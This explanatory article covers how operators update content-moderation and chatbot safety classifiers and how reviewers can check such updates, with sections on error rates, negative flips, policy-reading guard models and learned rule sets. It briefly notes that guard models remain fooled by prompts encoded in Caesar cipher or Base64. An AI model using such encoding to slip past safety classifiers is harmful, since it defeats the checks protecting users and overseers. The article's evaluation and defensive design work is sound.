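# Reviewable updates to content-moderation and safety classifiers

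## What a safety classifier is and what a reviewer can check when it changes

A safety classifier is a model that labels content as allowed or not allowed under a written policy. The content may be a social media post, a prompt to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply. Engineers also call it a guardrail, a guard model or a moderation classifier. In *Automated Content Moderation*, Keller (2022) calls these models essential for large platforms, which have more content than people can read. Keller also stresses that the models' performance depends on trade-offs the platform makes in design and deployment.

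Operators revise their classifiers often. An update is any change to a deployed classifier's policy text, rules, threshold, added parts or weights (the trained numbers inside the model). Each update changes what some people can post, ask or read, so it matters whether a person can check it before it goes live. Whether they can depends largely on how the operator made the change.

### From score to verdict

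OpenAI's moderation service is a typical case. A developer sends in text or an image, and the service returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 harm categories, such as harassment, self-harm and graphic violence. A higher score means more confidence that the content belongs in the category. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8.

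The operator blocks a post when its score reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, a post that scores 0.72 comes down and one that scores 0.68 stays up. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions, so developers choose the threshold. Many operators in effect use two thresholds, with human moderators reviewing the posts that score between them. Winder, Marsden and Rotundo (2023), in *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems*, interviewed platforms and moderation vendors for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and found that most keep such an "unsure" band. A wide band makes the classifier look better than it is because moderators handle the hard cases, but the cost of moderators keeps the band narrow.

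A classifier can go wrong in two directions, and each has its own rate:

- miss rate = violating items let through ÷ all violating items
- over-block rate = acceptable items blocked ÷ all acceptable items

Technical papers usually call the miss rate the false negative rate and the over-block rate the false positive rate. Raising a given model's threshold reduces over-blocking but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. The balance between the two rates also differs greatly between models. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, covers 18 guard models. Among them, the ShieldGemma series and LlamaGuard-2 had a much higher over-block rate than miss rate in every setting.

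Operators often publish some other figure, and a reviewer has to know what it is divided by. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, a share Meta calls precision. About one removal in ten was therefore a mistake, but fewer than one in 1,000 of all items posted that quarter were wrongly removed. The second figure is close to the over-block rate because nearly all posts are acceptable, and it looks a hundred times better than the first. Neither figure gives the number of people affected. Meta explains in *False Positive Volume* (2025) that even if precision stays the same, wrongful removals increase when total removals do.

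Figures for chatbot safeguards are also hard to interpret. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% over a month of real traffic for the classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models. That figure counts justified and unjustified refusals together, so wrongful refusals were at most 0.05% of traffic, but it doesn't show how much harmful content the classifiers missed. The researchers measured the rate in shadow mode, running the new version on live traffic without letting its verdicts take effect.

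### Why operators keep changing them

Evasion is the most obvious reason to retrain a classifier. The platforms that Winder and colleagues interviewed reported that they have to retrain frequently because malicious users quickly find ways round automated moderation. In the *TRACE* experiments, guard models remained vulnerable to some old tricks, including prompts rewritten in a Caesar cipher or in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters.

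New products can bring new harms. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed over 344,000 advertisements for "nudify" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of people without their consent, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The same publication also describes a policy change under which Meta would remove QAnon and Antifa content when it appears with signals of a threat. After such a change, a classifier trained on labels made under the old wording has learned a slightly different policy from the current one.

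Traffic also shifts when nobody is attacking the classifier and no rule has changed. Platforms told Winder and colleagues that models fail most often because users start to behave differently, and that what people post closely follows the news. *Hatevolution* (2025), a test of language models on hate speech from different years, found that between 2017 and 2022 most of the models got worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognising harmless ones. An average over both kinds of post can hide the decline in detection. *DriftGuard* (2026), which proposes separate monitors for different kinds of shift, points out that the overall mix of text may barely change while a classifier begins to miss more of the harmful text.

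None of these signals has to change the classifier automatically. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a framework for guarding AI agents, new agent functions, new attacks, shifts in traffic and confirmed errors all start an investigation, but none may alter the active policy automatically. Operators may be limited in how often they can investigate. In figures from January 2023, Winder and colleagues found retraining intervals ranging from an hour to a year and estimated that the largest platforms deployed around a thousand new models a day.

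### Where the change goes

An operator can intervene at five places, and a reviewer gets different material at each.

| Place of the change | What the operator alters | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Written instructions that the classifier reads along with each item | Two versions of a document, with the changed words marked |
| Rules | Explicit conditions for blocking or allowing | The rules added, deleted or reworded |
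| Threshold | The score at which the verdict changes | Two numbers |
| Small added part | A trained component attached to a model that otherwise stays fixed | A file of new weights, the training examples, test results |
| All the weights | The whole model, through retraining | A much larger file of new weights, the training data, test results |

Not every classifier offers the top row. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) separates models with built-in harm categories, such as ShieldGemma, WildGuard and OpenAI's moderation model, from models that take the policy as an input. Adding a category means retraining the first kind of model, but editing the policy document for the second. The paper's own model, also called CoPE, is of the second kind. Its nine billion parameters give an idea of how much a reviewer would face in trying to read a change in the bottom row directly.

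A classifier's verdicts can also change without any change to the classifier. A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a larger, fixed model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines what happens to probes when a developer replaces the larger model. A reviewer who compared the probe before and after the replacement would find no difference in the probe itself.

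### Five properties of a reviewable update

A reviewable update is one that a person can read, trace to a reason, test and undo. It helps if the update is also small. These properties need exact definitions because approaches to updating a classifier differ in how fully they achieve each one.

- An update is small when it alters few parts of the classifier: a sentence, a rule, a number. Small here describes the edit and not its effect.
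- It is readable when a person can look at the change itself and state what it should do.
- It is traceable when a record links it to a reason, such as an attack, a confirmed error or a policy decision, and to the data behind it.
- It is testable when the operator can run the old and the new version on the same labelled items and compare the verdicts before release.
- It is reversible when the operator has kept a snapshot, a stored and unchangeable copy of the old version, and can return to it.

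An update can have some of these properties and lack others. The clearest example is a threshold change. Suppose an operator raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80. The change is small, easy to read and quick to undo. Every item that scores from 0.70 up to 0.80 goes from blocked to allowed, so any new mistake is a miss. But a reviewer can't tell from the two thresholds how many items that is. It could be a handful a day or a tenth of all blocks.

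Meta made a change of this kind in early 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company had raised the thresholds of its automated systems, and that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to more people sharing such content and partly to its work on reducing mistakes. Meta had also switched off some error-prone systems, given others additional signals and added layers of review, so nobody outside the company can tell from these figures what effect the higher thresholds had. A reviewer may have been able to assess each change by itself, but an operator who releases several together can't tell which change caused which result.

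A threshold is also meaningful only for the scores of one version. OpenAI warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service, and that policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time". In *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the developer adharbertwork complained that switching to the newer model had raised the number of flagged items from about 10 a day to about 1,000, out of a few thousand, and that higher thresholds had not fixed the problem. This is a single unverified anecdote, but it fits the warning.

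Full retraining is a large change that a reviewer can't read, and it may make the model lose earlier abilities, but the operator can test the result and go back to the old version. Winder and colleagues describe platforms that routinely run a new model in shadow mode, expose it to a small share of live traffic, and restore the previous version if something goes wrong. Faults are harder to trace because platforms delete data to protect privacy and obey the law. Once the training data is gone, an investigator may be unable to show that it caused a fault. Restoring the old classifier also doesn't undo the decisions the new one made. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled its wrongful removals for a very brief part of the fourth quarter of 2025.

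Testing assumes that the correct labels have not changed. If the policy changes, some old labels become wrong, and someone has to relabel the test items before a comparison is valid. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* leaves successive releases of Llama Guard, a family of guard models, out of its main comparisons because the releases changed the list of hazards as well as the model. Changes in how people label can also shift the figures. The measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

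### A better average with new mistakes in it

On a test of 1,000 items with fixed labels, the old version of a classifier might get 50 wrong and the new version 40. The error rate, which is the usual summary, falls from 5% to 4%, so the update looks like a modest success.

An item-by-item comparison shows that the new version corrected 30 of the old version's 50 mistakes but misjudged 20 items that the old version had judged correctly, leaving 40 mistakes in total. Those 20 items are called negative flips, and they make up 2% of the test. If the test resembles real traffic, an operator that handles a million items a day would see 20,000 new errors a day, along with 30,000 corrections.

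A reviewer cannot determine the number of negative flips from the error totals alone. If errors fall from 50 to 40, there may have been no negative flips (ten mistakes corrected, none added) or as many as 40 (all 50 corrected, 40 added). A reviewer also cannot tell from the totals which kinds of error changed. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 items violate the policy, and that the old version missed 20 of them and wrongly blocked 30 acceptable ones. If the new version corrects all 30 wrongful blocks but adds 20 misses, total errors still fall to 40 and the over-block rate falls from 3.75% to zero, but the miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%.

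A reviewer needs to look at the disagreement set, the items on which the two versions give different verdicts. Because there are only two possible verdicts, this set contains exactly the 30 corrections and the 20 negative flips, so the reviewer checks 50 items instead of 1,000. An operator can collect such a set from unlabeled live traffic by running both versions on it, then ask people to judge only the items where they disagree. Many of these items are likely to be borderline. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), harmless prompts that a model began to refuse after an intervention had scores nearer the threshold than those it kept answering, though closeness to the threshold did not explain every error.

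The term negative flip comes from work on image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained the same network twice on the same data from different random starting points. Both copies reached 78.3% accuracy, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If each copy was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would produce negative flips on 5.2% of the test images with no gain in accuracy. Text moderation has the same problem. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research in which moderation classifiers of comparable accuracy gave different labels to the same content because of minor choices in training.

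Published negative-flip rates can't always be compared directly, because authors divide by different totals. Yan and colleagues divide by all test items, as does *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), a study of classifiers retrained on added data. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the items that the old version got right. In the example above, the first method gives 2.0% and the second gives 20 ÷ 950, or 2.1%. The gap is trivial here but grows as the old version's accuracy falls.

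### Four ways to make the change

Operators and researchers have four main ways of updating a classifier, and some systems combine them. They can edit the written policy without changing the model. They can have a program learn from examples a small set of rules for people to read. They can train a small part and attach it to a fixed classifier. Or they can retrain the whole model and judge it by its results. They can also change the threshold with any of these.

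The choice among them depends on four questions of fact. If a person can read a change, can they predict how the classifier will behave? Do tests catch the harm an update does, including in places nobody thought to look? Can attackers steer an update, or learn from it how to get past the classifier? And can human reviewers keep up with the revisions and still notice problems?

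## The case for changing the written policy and leaving the model alone

Most safety classifiers are never given the policy they enforce. They have to infer it from thousands of labelled examples, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, so changing the policy requires new labels and new training.

Models such as CoPE read the policy along with each item, so the operator updates them by editing a document. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify, 2025) named this approach after the prompt, the text that a language model takes as input. The approach suits reviewers because each edit is small, is written in the same terms as the decision that led to it, and can be undone by restoring the old text. Anyone can also test the old and new wording on the same items without training a model.

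Willner (2026) makes the case in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*. He has a stake in it, since he co-founded Zentropi, which sells a content classification product built on this approach, and is one of the two lead authors on the CoPE paper, which describes the model behind the product. He argues that enforcement always lags behind policy because relabelling data takes weeks or months. His example is a classifier for requests to undress real people in photographs. It took about an hour to build, half of it spent on edge cases, and did well on real requests collected from X. Willner had not tested it on a second set and expected somewhat lower accuracy there, but an operator who finds gaps can revise the policy again.

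The hour covers writing the policy and refining it on one set of examples. Finding out how well the policy works elsewhere takes longer. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that the pace of such updates depends on how fast people can write, evaluate and try out new prompts.

### Training a model to follow the text it is given

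A general-purpose language model learns a rough concept of hate speech during training. If it classifies content by that concept instead of the written policy, editing the policy will have little effect. Willner says that even frontier models tend to classify in line with their own safety training.

Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE with a method they call Contradictory Example Training, which is designed to stop the model from relying on a memorised idea of what hate speech usually looks like. Each training example consists of a policy, a piece of content and the correct label under that policy. The same content appears repeatedly with different policies and opposite labels. For example, one hate speech policy might forbid even microaggressions against a long list of groups, while another forbids only violent threats against a few. A snide remark about one of those groups breaks the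 first policy but not the second, so a model that ignores the policy and labels the remark the same way both times will get one label wrong.

They began with one moderately strict policy in each of seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, and wrote four variants of each, from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also made three to five further versions of every policy, each time removing one definition or protected group and changing nothing else. One starting policy could produce 15 to 25 policies this way. The near-identical versions are the closest thing in the training data to a real update, where one clause changes and the labels of some items change with it.

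The method needs policies that give one clear answer for each item, because under a vague policy the model can end up labelling by general impressions. To find vague passages, the team had a language model paraphrase each draft. SafetyKit, a tool powered by GPT-4, then labelled the same content under both wordings. People reviewed only the items whose two labels differed, correcting labels and clarifying the draft. They repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score above 0.9.

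F1 combines precision, the share of blocks that are correct, with recall, which is one minus the miss rate.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The paper defines a clear policy as one on which independent human readers agree. This procedure instead measured whether one AI tool gave the same verdicts under two wordings, so a policy could pass and human readers could still disagree about it. The procedure is still useful before releasing an edited policy, because it finds the items whose verdicts depend on phrasing.

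CoPE is Google's open model Gemma 2 plus a small set of trained weights. It returns 0 or 1 in under 200 milliseconds on one data-centre processor. The evaluation used content and policy versions kept out of training, and compared CoPE with GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model.

| Test | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 | CoPE miss rate | GPT-4o miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, authors' own set | 91% | 87% | 7% | 22% |
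| Hate speech, public Ethos set | 84% | 84% | 12% | 22% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% | 13% | 11% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 17% | 28% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 7% | 7% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 22% | 83% |

These are good results for a small model, though GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models have overtaken it. The harassment score suggests that some subjects are harder than others to write a policy for or label consistently. CoPE's precision on harassment was 69%, so about three in ten of its harassment flags were wrong. All the tests were in US English. The held-out policies were also variants of the same starting policies, so most of the table shows how CoPE handles a revised policy on a familiar subject and is weaker evidence of how it would handle a policy on a new one.

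High scores do not prove that a model is following the policy text. *LPG* (2026), which proposes its own policy-reading guardrail, describes a more direct test. For each item that broke a policy, the researchers deleted only the rule or rules it had broken, which made "safe" the correct verdict, and ran the classifier again. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%.

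That last figure is surprising because DynaGuard exists to apply policies that users write. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) reported that the model was competitive with frontier reasoning models at spotting violations of such policies. A model can apparently do well at finding violations and still fail to account for a rule's removal. This matters a great deal to a reviewer because deleting a rule is about the easiest edit to read.

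Other teams have begun to train and test for this directly. *SingGuard* (2026) uses training examples in which the same content gets different labels under different active rules, much as CoPE does. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) scores image classifiers on whether they change their verdict when the policy changes but the image does not. But in June 2026, *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that read their policy, still called systematic evaluation of this ability largely unexplored.

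### OpenAI's version, with reasons attached

OpenAI released two open-weight models of this kind in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Each takes a policy and an item as input and outputs its reasoning, then a verdict. Both are based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments on policy-labelling tasks.

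OpenAI says Safety Reasoner lets it update policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. The company often launches a new product under stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns the risks.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which each item came with several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the model got all of them right. The larger model got 46.3% of items right and the smaller 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking, 32.5% for the original gpt-oss-120b and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. This scoring is strict, since with five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time. But an operator who wants one model to apply a whole rulebook needs all the answers to be right, and even the best model on this test failed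 on nearly half the items.

The written reasons help with review. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with ROOST, a group that promotes open safety tools, suggests asking the model to return the number of the rule an item broke. After an edit, a reviewer can then see which verdicts cite the changed rule. However, the technical report warns that the reasons can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was given. A reviewer can use them to find cases worth checking, but still has to decide whether each verdict was right.

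### How Uber updates a policy

*Persona Guardrail* describes the fullest update process of this kind. Uber uses the system to keep its AI agents to their intended jobs, so that a ride-booking assistant doesn't give medical advice, for example. The engineers considered four designs, including a classifier fine-tuned on examples for particular agents. It did well on those agents but worse on new ones and when an agent's permitted scope changed, so it would have needed regular retraining. The engineers instead chose a general language model that is given a description of the agent's scope.

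The policy for each agent consists of four lists. They set out the allowed and blocked intents for user requests, and the same for the agent's replies. An intent is a short description of a kind of request or reply. A language model drafts the first list of allowed intents, the allowlist, from the agent's code and product requirements. After that, updates go through a fixed cycle:

1. The team makes a copy of the current lists and edits the copy. The active policy stays as it is.
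2. Before anyone proposes a change, the team divides its examples into a discovery pool, for finding problems, and held-out pools, for testing the solution. Near-duplicates, related conversations and variants of one attack stay on the same side of the divide.
3. A program called the proposer groups the errors in the discovery pool and suggests edits to the draft. It cannot change labels, approve its own suggestion or alter the active policy.
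4. The draft runs on three held-out pools: clear-cut cases that every version should get right, attacks and difficult boundary cases, and a sample of live traffic. It has to meet preset thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed.
5. A person who is independent of the proposal reviews it. No policy becomes active without this step.
6. The approved lists, frozen as a snapshot, run in shadow mode on sampled traffic. The team then studies the disagreement set.
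7. The snapshot takes effect for a limited part of the traffic and then for all of it. If something gets worse, the operator stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous snapshot.

The conditions in step 4 form an acceptance gate, which an update must pass before deployment. The restrictions on the proposer protect that gate, because a program that could change labels could make its own suggestion pass. To label live traffic, Uber has a stronger model judge each sampled interaction without seeing the guardrail's decision. People then settle the disagreements and review a sample of the agreements. If they checked only the disagreements, they would never find a mistake that both models had made.

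Each of Uber's agents has its own lists, so a bad edit usually affects only one agent. The exception is a central blocklist of common attacks, where one added line takes effect across all the agents. A reviewer who sees only that line can't tell how widely it applies.

### What one revision achieved

Uber's researchers tested the approach on PAGE, a benchmark they built with four imaginary agents for office work, Slack, banking and travel. The main comparison used 2,000 messages, about half of which the classifier was supposed to block. The researchers left the model unchanged and varied only the text it received.

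| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy | Miss rate | Over-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist | 93.2% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist after one revision | 95.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist only | 71.2% | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 94.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% |

The first allowlist reduced the number of wrongly approved messages from 249 to 99. The researchers then revised it in a step that resembles a routine update. They studied the errors, tightened intents that were too broad and clarified the limits of each agent's job. The revision reduced wrongly approved messages to 47, while wrongful blocks went from 37 to 36. These totals don't give the number of negative flips.

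Most of the improvement came from catching more requests that were harmless but outside the agent's job, such as asking the banking agent to book a restaurant. The detection rates imply that about 212 of the original 249 misses were out-of-scope requests like these and 37 were attacks. After the revision, the classifier missed about 32 out-of-scope requests and 15 attacks. A general description is enough to catch most overt attacks, while the allowlist defines the limits of the agent's job. A blocklist can't define those limits, and on its own it caught 14.5% of the out-of-scope requests.

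Adding the blocklist to the allowlist caught 27 more messages that should have been blocked and 46 more that should not have been. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the traffic. If only one request in a hundred should be blocked, then in 100,000 requests the blocklist would stop 27 more bad ones and about 4,500 more good ones. An operator guarding against something very dangerous might accept that, but a taxi company probably wouldn't. The wording of the edit would be the same in both cases, so a reviewer needs to know the traffic as well as the text.

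The 95.9% may be inflated, because the researchers revised the list after studying errors on the same benchmark that they used to score it. An appendix describes how they checked this by splitting PAGE into separate parts and scoring each version on a part that had not influenced it. With two parts, accuracy rose from 92.4% to 96.0% after the revision, and the miss rate fell from 11.0% to 4.8%. With three parts and a second revision, accuracy rose from 91.9% to 96.1% and then 96.7%. The second revision cut the miss rate from 5.1% to 2.7% but raised the over-block rate from 2.7% to 3.9%.

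The check makes it unlikely that the gain comes only from tuning to known errors, but it has two weaknesses. Each version ran on a different part of the data, so some of the difference between versions may come from differences in the data. The parts also resemble each other, because templates produced many of the attacks and only 83% of the messages in the main set are unique.

PAGE also bases its labels on the same allowlist that the classifier reads, a limitation that no split can remove. The benchmark therefore tests whether the classifier applies the list correctly, but does not measure whether the list is right. If the list omitted a legitimate kind of request, the label and the classifier would both be wrong, and the score would not drop.

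Uber reports that in live use the guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of interactions and wrongly allows fewer than 2%, but it gives no sample sizes. When Uber was choosing a model, the one it later deployed approved 15% of a set of generic attacks, so the rate of wrong approvals depends heavily on which attacks are in the test.

### Length, speed and wording

Advocates of this approach admit several limits, the most immediate of which is policy length. The user guide for gpt-oss-safeguard reports that the model works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a few hundred words), though it can handle about 10,000. Adding more policies to the same prompt causes "small but meaningful" losses of accuracy. The guide advises operators with long policies to compress each one to 300 to 600 tokens. The classifier then applies a summary, which a reviewer has to check against the policy the company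 adopted.

In an experiment with GPT-4o-mini on requests for music playlists, Palla and colleagues found that average accuracy rose as they added facts and examples to the policy, although the effect differed between categories. When they expressed the same information in more words, accuracy was the lowest of all the styles they tried. Padding, rather than length itself, seems to reduce accuracy, which is a problem for policies that have grown through years of exceptions and clarifications.

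Reading a policy for every item also takes time and money. OpenAI says safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. To reduce the load in areas such as biology and self-harm, it uses small conventional classifiers to pick out relevant items and sends only those to Safety Reasoner. If an edit adds a new kind of harm to the policy but the small classifier doesn't pick out items of that kind, the edit will have no effect on them until the operator retrains the classifier too.

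Uber keeps its guardrail fast by having the model answer with a single token and by reusing the computation for the part of the prompt that never changes, about 93% of the input. In load tests on a single processor, 90% of calls took about 60 milliseconds or less. The policy and the message together must fit in 4,096 tokens, so a longer policy leaves less room for the message. The system rejects prompts above the limit, 2.1% of production traffic, before they reach the model. The paper doesn't specify whether its production error rates include these rejections. If they don't, the true share of legitimate users turned away could be higher than 1%.

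Some newer models reason at length only when a case requires it. SingGuard has a fast mode that gives a label at once, a slow mode that goes through the policy rule by rule, and a hybrid mode that stops early when it is confident. *AdaGuard* (2026), which describes another guardrail that takes its policies at run time, lists several similar attempts to limit reasoning. Conventional classifiers may still be worth keeping for their performance as well as their speed. OpenAI says in its technical report that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for more complex risks.

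The most important limit for review is that verdicts depend on how the model interprets the policy's wording. Palla and colleagues wrote the same policy in several styles. A version with altered punctuation scored 78.90% and a more concise version scored 78.97%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the model gave different verdicts on some of the same requests under the two versions. An editor who only corrects punctuation may therefore change some verdicts without expecting to.

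This makes it hard to decide which edits need a record. Palla and colleagues note that documenting every small change is a burden, but leaving some out makes it difficult to trace how enforcement has shifted. They propose a "prompt genealogy", a version history that records every change to wording and format and the reason for it. Software teams already keep such histories for code, so the burden is probably manageable. The history alone won't show whether a bad verdict came from the policy's language, the model's interpretation of it or the combination.

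Different models can also apply the same policy text differently. In Uber's comparison for one production agent, the model Uber chose approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests, while a smaller model from the same family approved only 49% to 67%. To go back to an earlier state, an operator therefore needs both the old policy text and the exact model that applied it. An operator that runs its own copy of an open model can keep both, but one that rents a model from another company may not be able to. Neumann and colleagues add that the provider's instructions take priority over the operator's. They conclude that a written policy can't guarantee the model's behaviour and that operators must evaluate the policy's effects.

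*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a way to update a classifier without rewording its instructions. The model and the prompt stay fixed, and the operator changes only a library of cases. A reviewer would look at the cases added or removed, much as a lawyer follows new precedents.

Some judgments are hard to write down. Willner accepts that a rule such as "this feels creepy" may not work for a machine, and that his method suits categories on which people can reasonably agree. This limitation could influence which rules a platform adopts. Palla and colleagues worry that policy teams will come to prefer simple rules that a model can apply over rules that fit the case. Neumann and colleagues expect that volunteer communities may reword their guidelines so that the AI doesn't misread them.

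## The case for learning a short, limited set of rules

People need to know what they want a policy to say before they can edit it by hand, and they often don't know. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 non-programmers to build personal filters for YouTube comments. Participants spent up to 15 minutes on each of three methods: labelling examples, writing rules and prompting a language model. Prompting generally produced the best filters, mainly because they missed fewer unwanted comments. But participants found labelling easiest when they could recognise an unwanted comment but couldn't define what was wrong with it. They struggled to improve their filters with all three methods, and the scores of prompted filters often stopped rising within five minutes.

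A program can take over the search for the right wording by collecting the classifier's mistakes, looking for what they have in common, and proposing rules that would have prevented them. The case for this approach depends on limiting the program to a restricted list of rules that a person can read. A reviewer can then check which mistakes led to each rule and delete a bad one without retraining anything. The approach also suits operators who receive few error reports, since a handful may justify a new rule but would be far too few to retrain a model.

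### What moderators have learned from writing rules

Reddit's volunteer moderators have long used readable rules through AutoModerator, a program that removes or flags posts matching conditions they have written, such as a forbidden phrase. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (Jhaver, Birman and colleagues, 2019), based on interviews with 16 moderators, describes heavy reliance on it. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) reports that moderators often have to review AutoModerator's removals and answer complaints about them. *ModSandbox* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2022) also found that moderators spend a lot of time checking that their rules work as intended. Moderators know exactly which words a rule matches, but not who uses those words or why, and *ModSandbox* lists being unable to estimate a rule's effect in advance among their main difficulties.

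In *Rule By Example*, Clarke, Hall and colleagues (2023) measured how badly simple rules can perform. They treated each entry in a list of 2,957 hateful words and phrases as a rule and ran the list on three collections of posts. They then trained a small language model with and without the list.

| Test set | Miss rate, rules alone | F1, rules alone | F1, model alone | F1, model with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
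| HateXplain | 31% | 72% | 82% | 84% |
| Jigsaw (Wikipedia comments) | 64% | 23% | 58% | 60% |
| CAD (Reddit posts) | 81% | 29% | 46% | 48% |

A second list came from the words that HateXplain's annotators marked as their reasons for calling a post hateful. Its 670 rules missed only 2% of hateful posts, but the published figures imply that they also blocked about 92% of acceptable posts.

In the combined system, each rule comes with an example post that it correctly catches. One neural network encodes the new post, another encodes the examples attached to the rules it triggers, and the verdict depends on how similar the two encodings are. A reviewer can trace a flagged post to the rules and examples nearest to it. Clarke and colleagues say that an operator can add a rule and an example without retraining, though their main experiments don't test this. The rules help the model a little, but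 the verdict still comes from the neural networks. Anyone can understand a single entry, but few reviewers would read all 2,957.

Reddit is now trying rules written in ordinary language. Android Authority (2026) reports that Reddit's new Rules Hub uses a language model to enforce community rules, and that Reddit first tested it with moderators from more than 700 communities. Reddit thinks the tool could eventually take over many of AutoModerator's jobs but says it isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

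### Limits on the list

Research on interpretable machine learning offers more exact ways to keep a list readable. A rule set has the form "block if (A and B) or C", where the letters are conditions and "or" separates the rules. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) defines the complexity of a set as the total length of its rules, which is three conditions in this example. The algorithm limits both the length of each rule and the total. Researchers count rules and conditions partly because interpretability has no rigorous definition, as *Learning Optimal Decision Sets and Lists with SAT* acknowledges.

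A cap on length helps little if reviewers can't understand the conditions. A reviewer can check "contains this phrase" or "comes from an account less than a day old", but not "scores above 0.3 on the model's 212th internal feature". The operator therefore also has to limit what a rule may test. Clarke and colleagues, for example, don't accept a machine learning model as a rule.

Overlap is harder to control. Suppose one rule blocks posts that contain a slur and another allows posts that quote abuse to report it. Many posts will satisfy both. *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) points out that overlapping rules are ambiguous and need a way to resolve conflicts. One solution is to order the rules and apply the first that matches, but then understanding the tenth rule requires reading the nine before it. In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) instead learn sets of independent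 if-then rules and try to keep the overlap small. In their user study, people answered questions about these sets faster and more accurately than about other rule-based models.

Even a short list of rules can be hard to reason about. *No silver bullet* argues that models usually considered interpretable, including rule sets, still need explanations. It applies a demanding test, under which a person should be able to find, just by looking, a smallest set of facts about an item that guarantees the verdict.

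### A penalty for changing rules

Limits on size and overlap describe a good list, but an operator revising a classifier already has a list, and a reviewer has to check what is different. The operator can include that work in the objective:

cost = mistakes + λ × number of rules + μ × number of rules changed

Here λ (lambda) and μ (mu) are weights that the operator chooses. The number of changes is the number of rules added plus the number deleted, so a reworded rule counts twice. The first two terms are familiar from rule learning. *PyIDS*, by Filip and Kliegr, describes software that lets users set such weights. The third term is an extension for revisions and is not an established part of these methods.

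Suppose the current list has five rules and makes 60 mistakes on 1,000 labelled items. A program proposes two replacements. One is a rebuilt list that keeps one old rule and adds three new ones, and the other is an amended list that keeps all five and adds one. The operator sets λ at 2 and μ at 3, and so accepts up to three extra mistakes per 1,000 items to avoid one change.

| List | Mistakes | Rules | Changes | Cost without third term | Full cost |
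|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60 | 5 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Rebuilt | 30 | 4 | 7 | 38 | 59 |
| Amended | 36 | 6 | 1 | 48 | 51 |

Without the third term, the rebuilt list wins because it is shorter and more accurate. Adding the term makes the amended list win, provided μ is above about 1.7. The amended list makes six more mistakes per 1,000 items, but a single new rule accounts for every changed verdict. With the rebuilt list, a reviewer would have to work out which of seven changes was responsible for each changed verdict.

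A cap on the number of changes would be simpler. An operator that allows at most two changes per revision would reject the rebuilt list, however accurate it is. Under a cap or a high penalty, though, the list may slowly become a collection of patches, so an occasional full rebuild, with a longer review, may be worth scheduling. Neither a cap nor a penalty limits how many posts a change affects.

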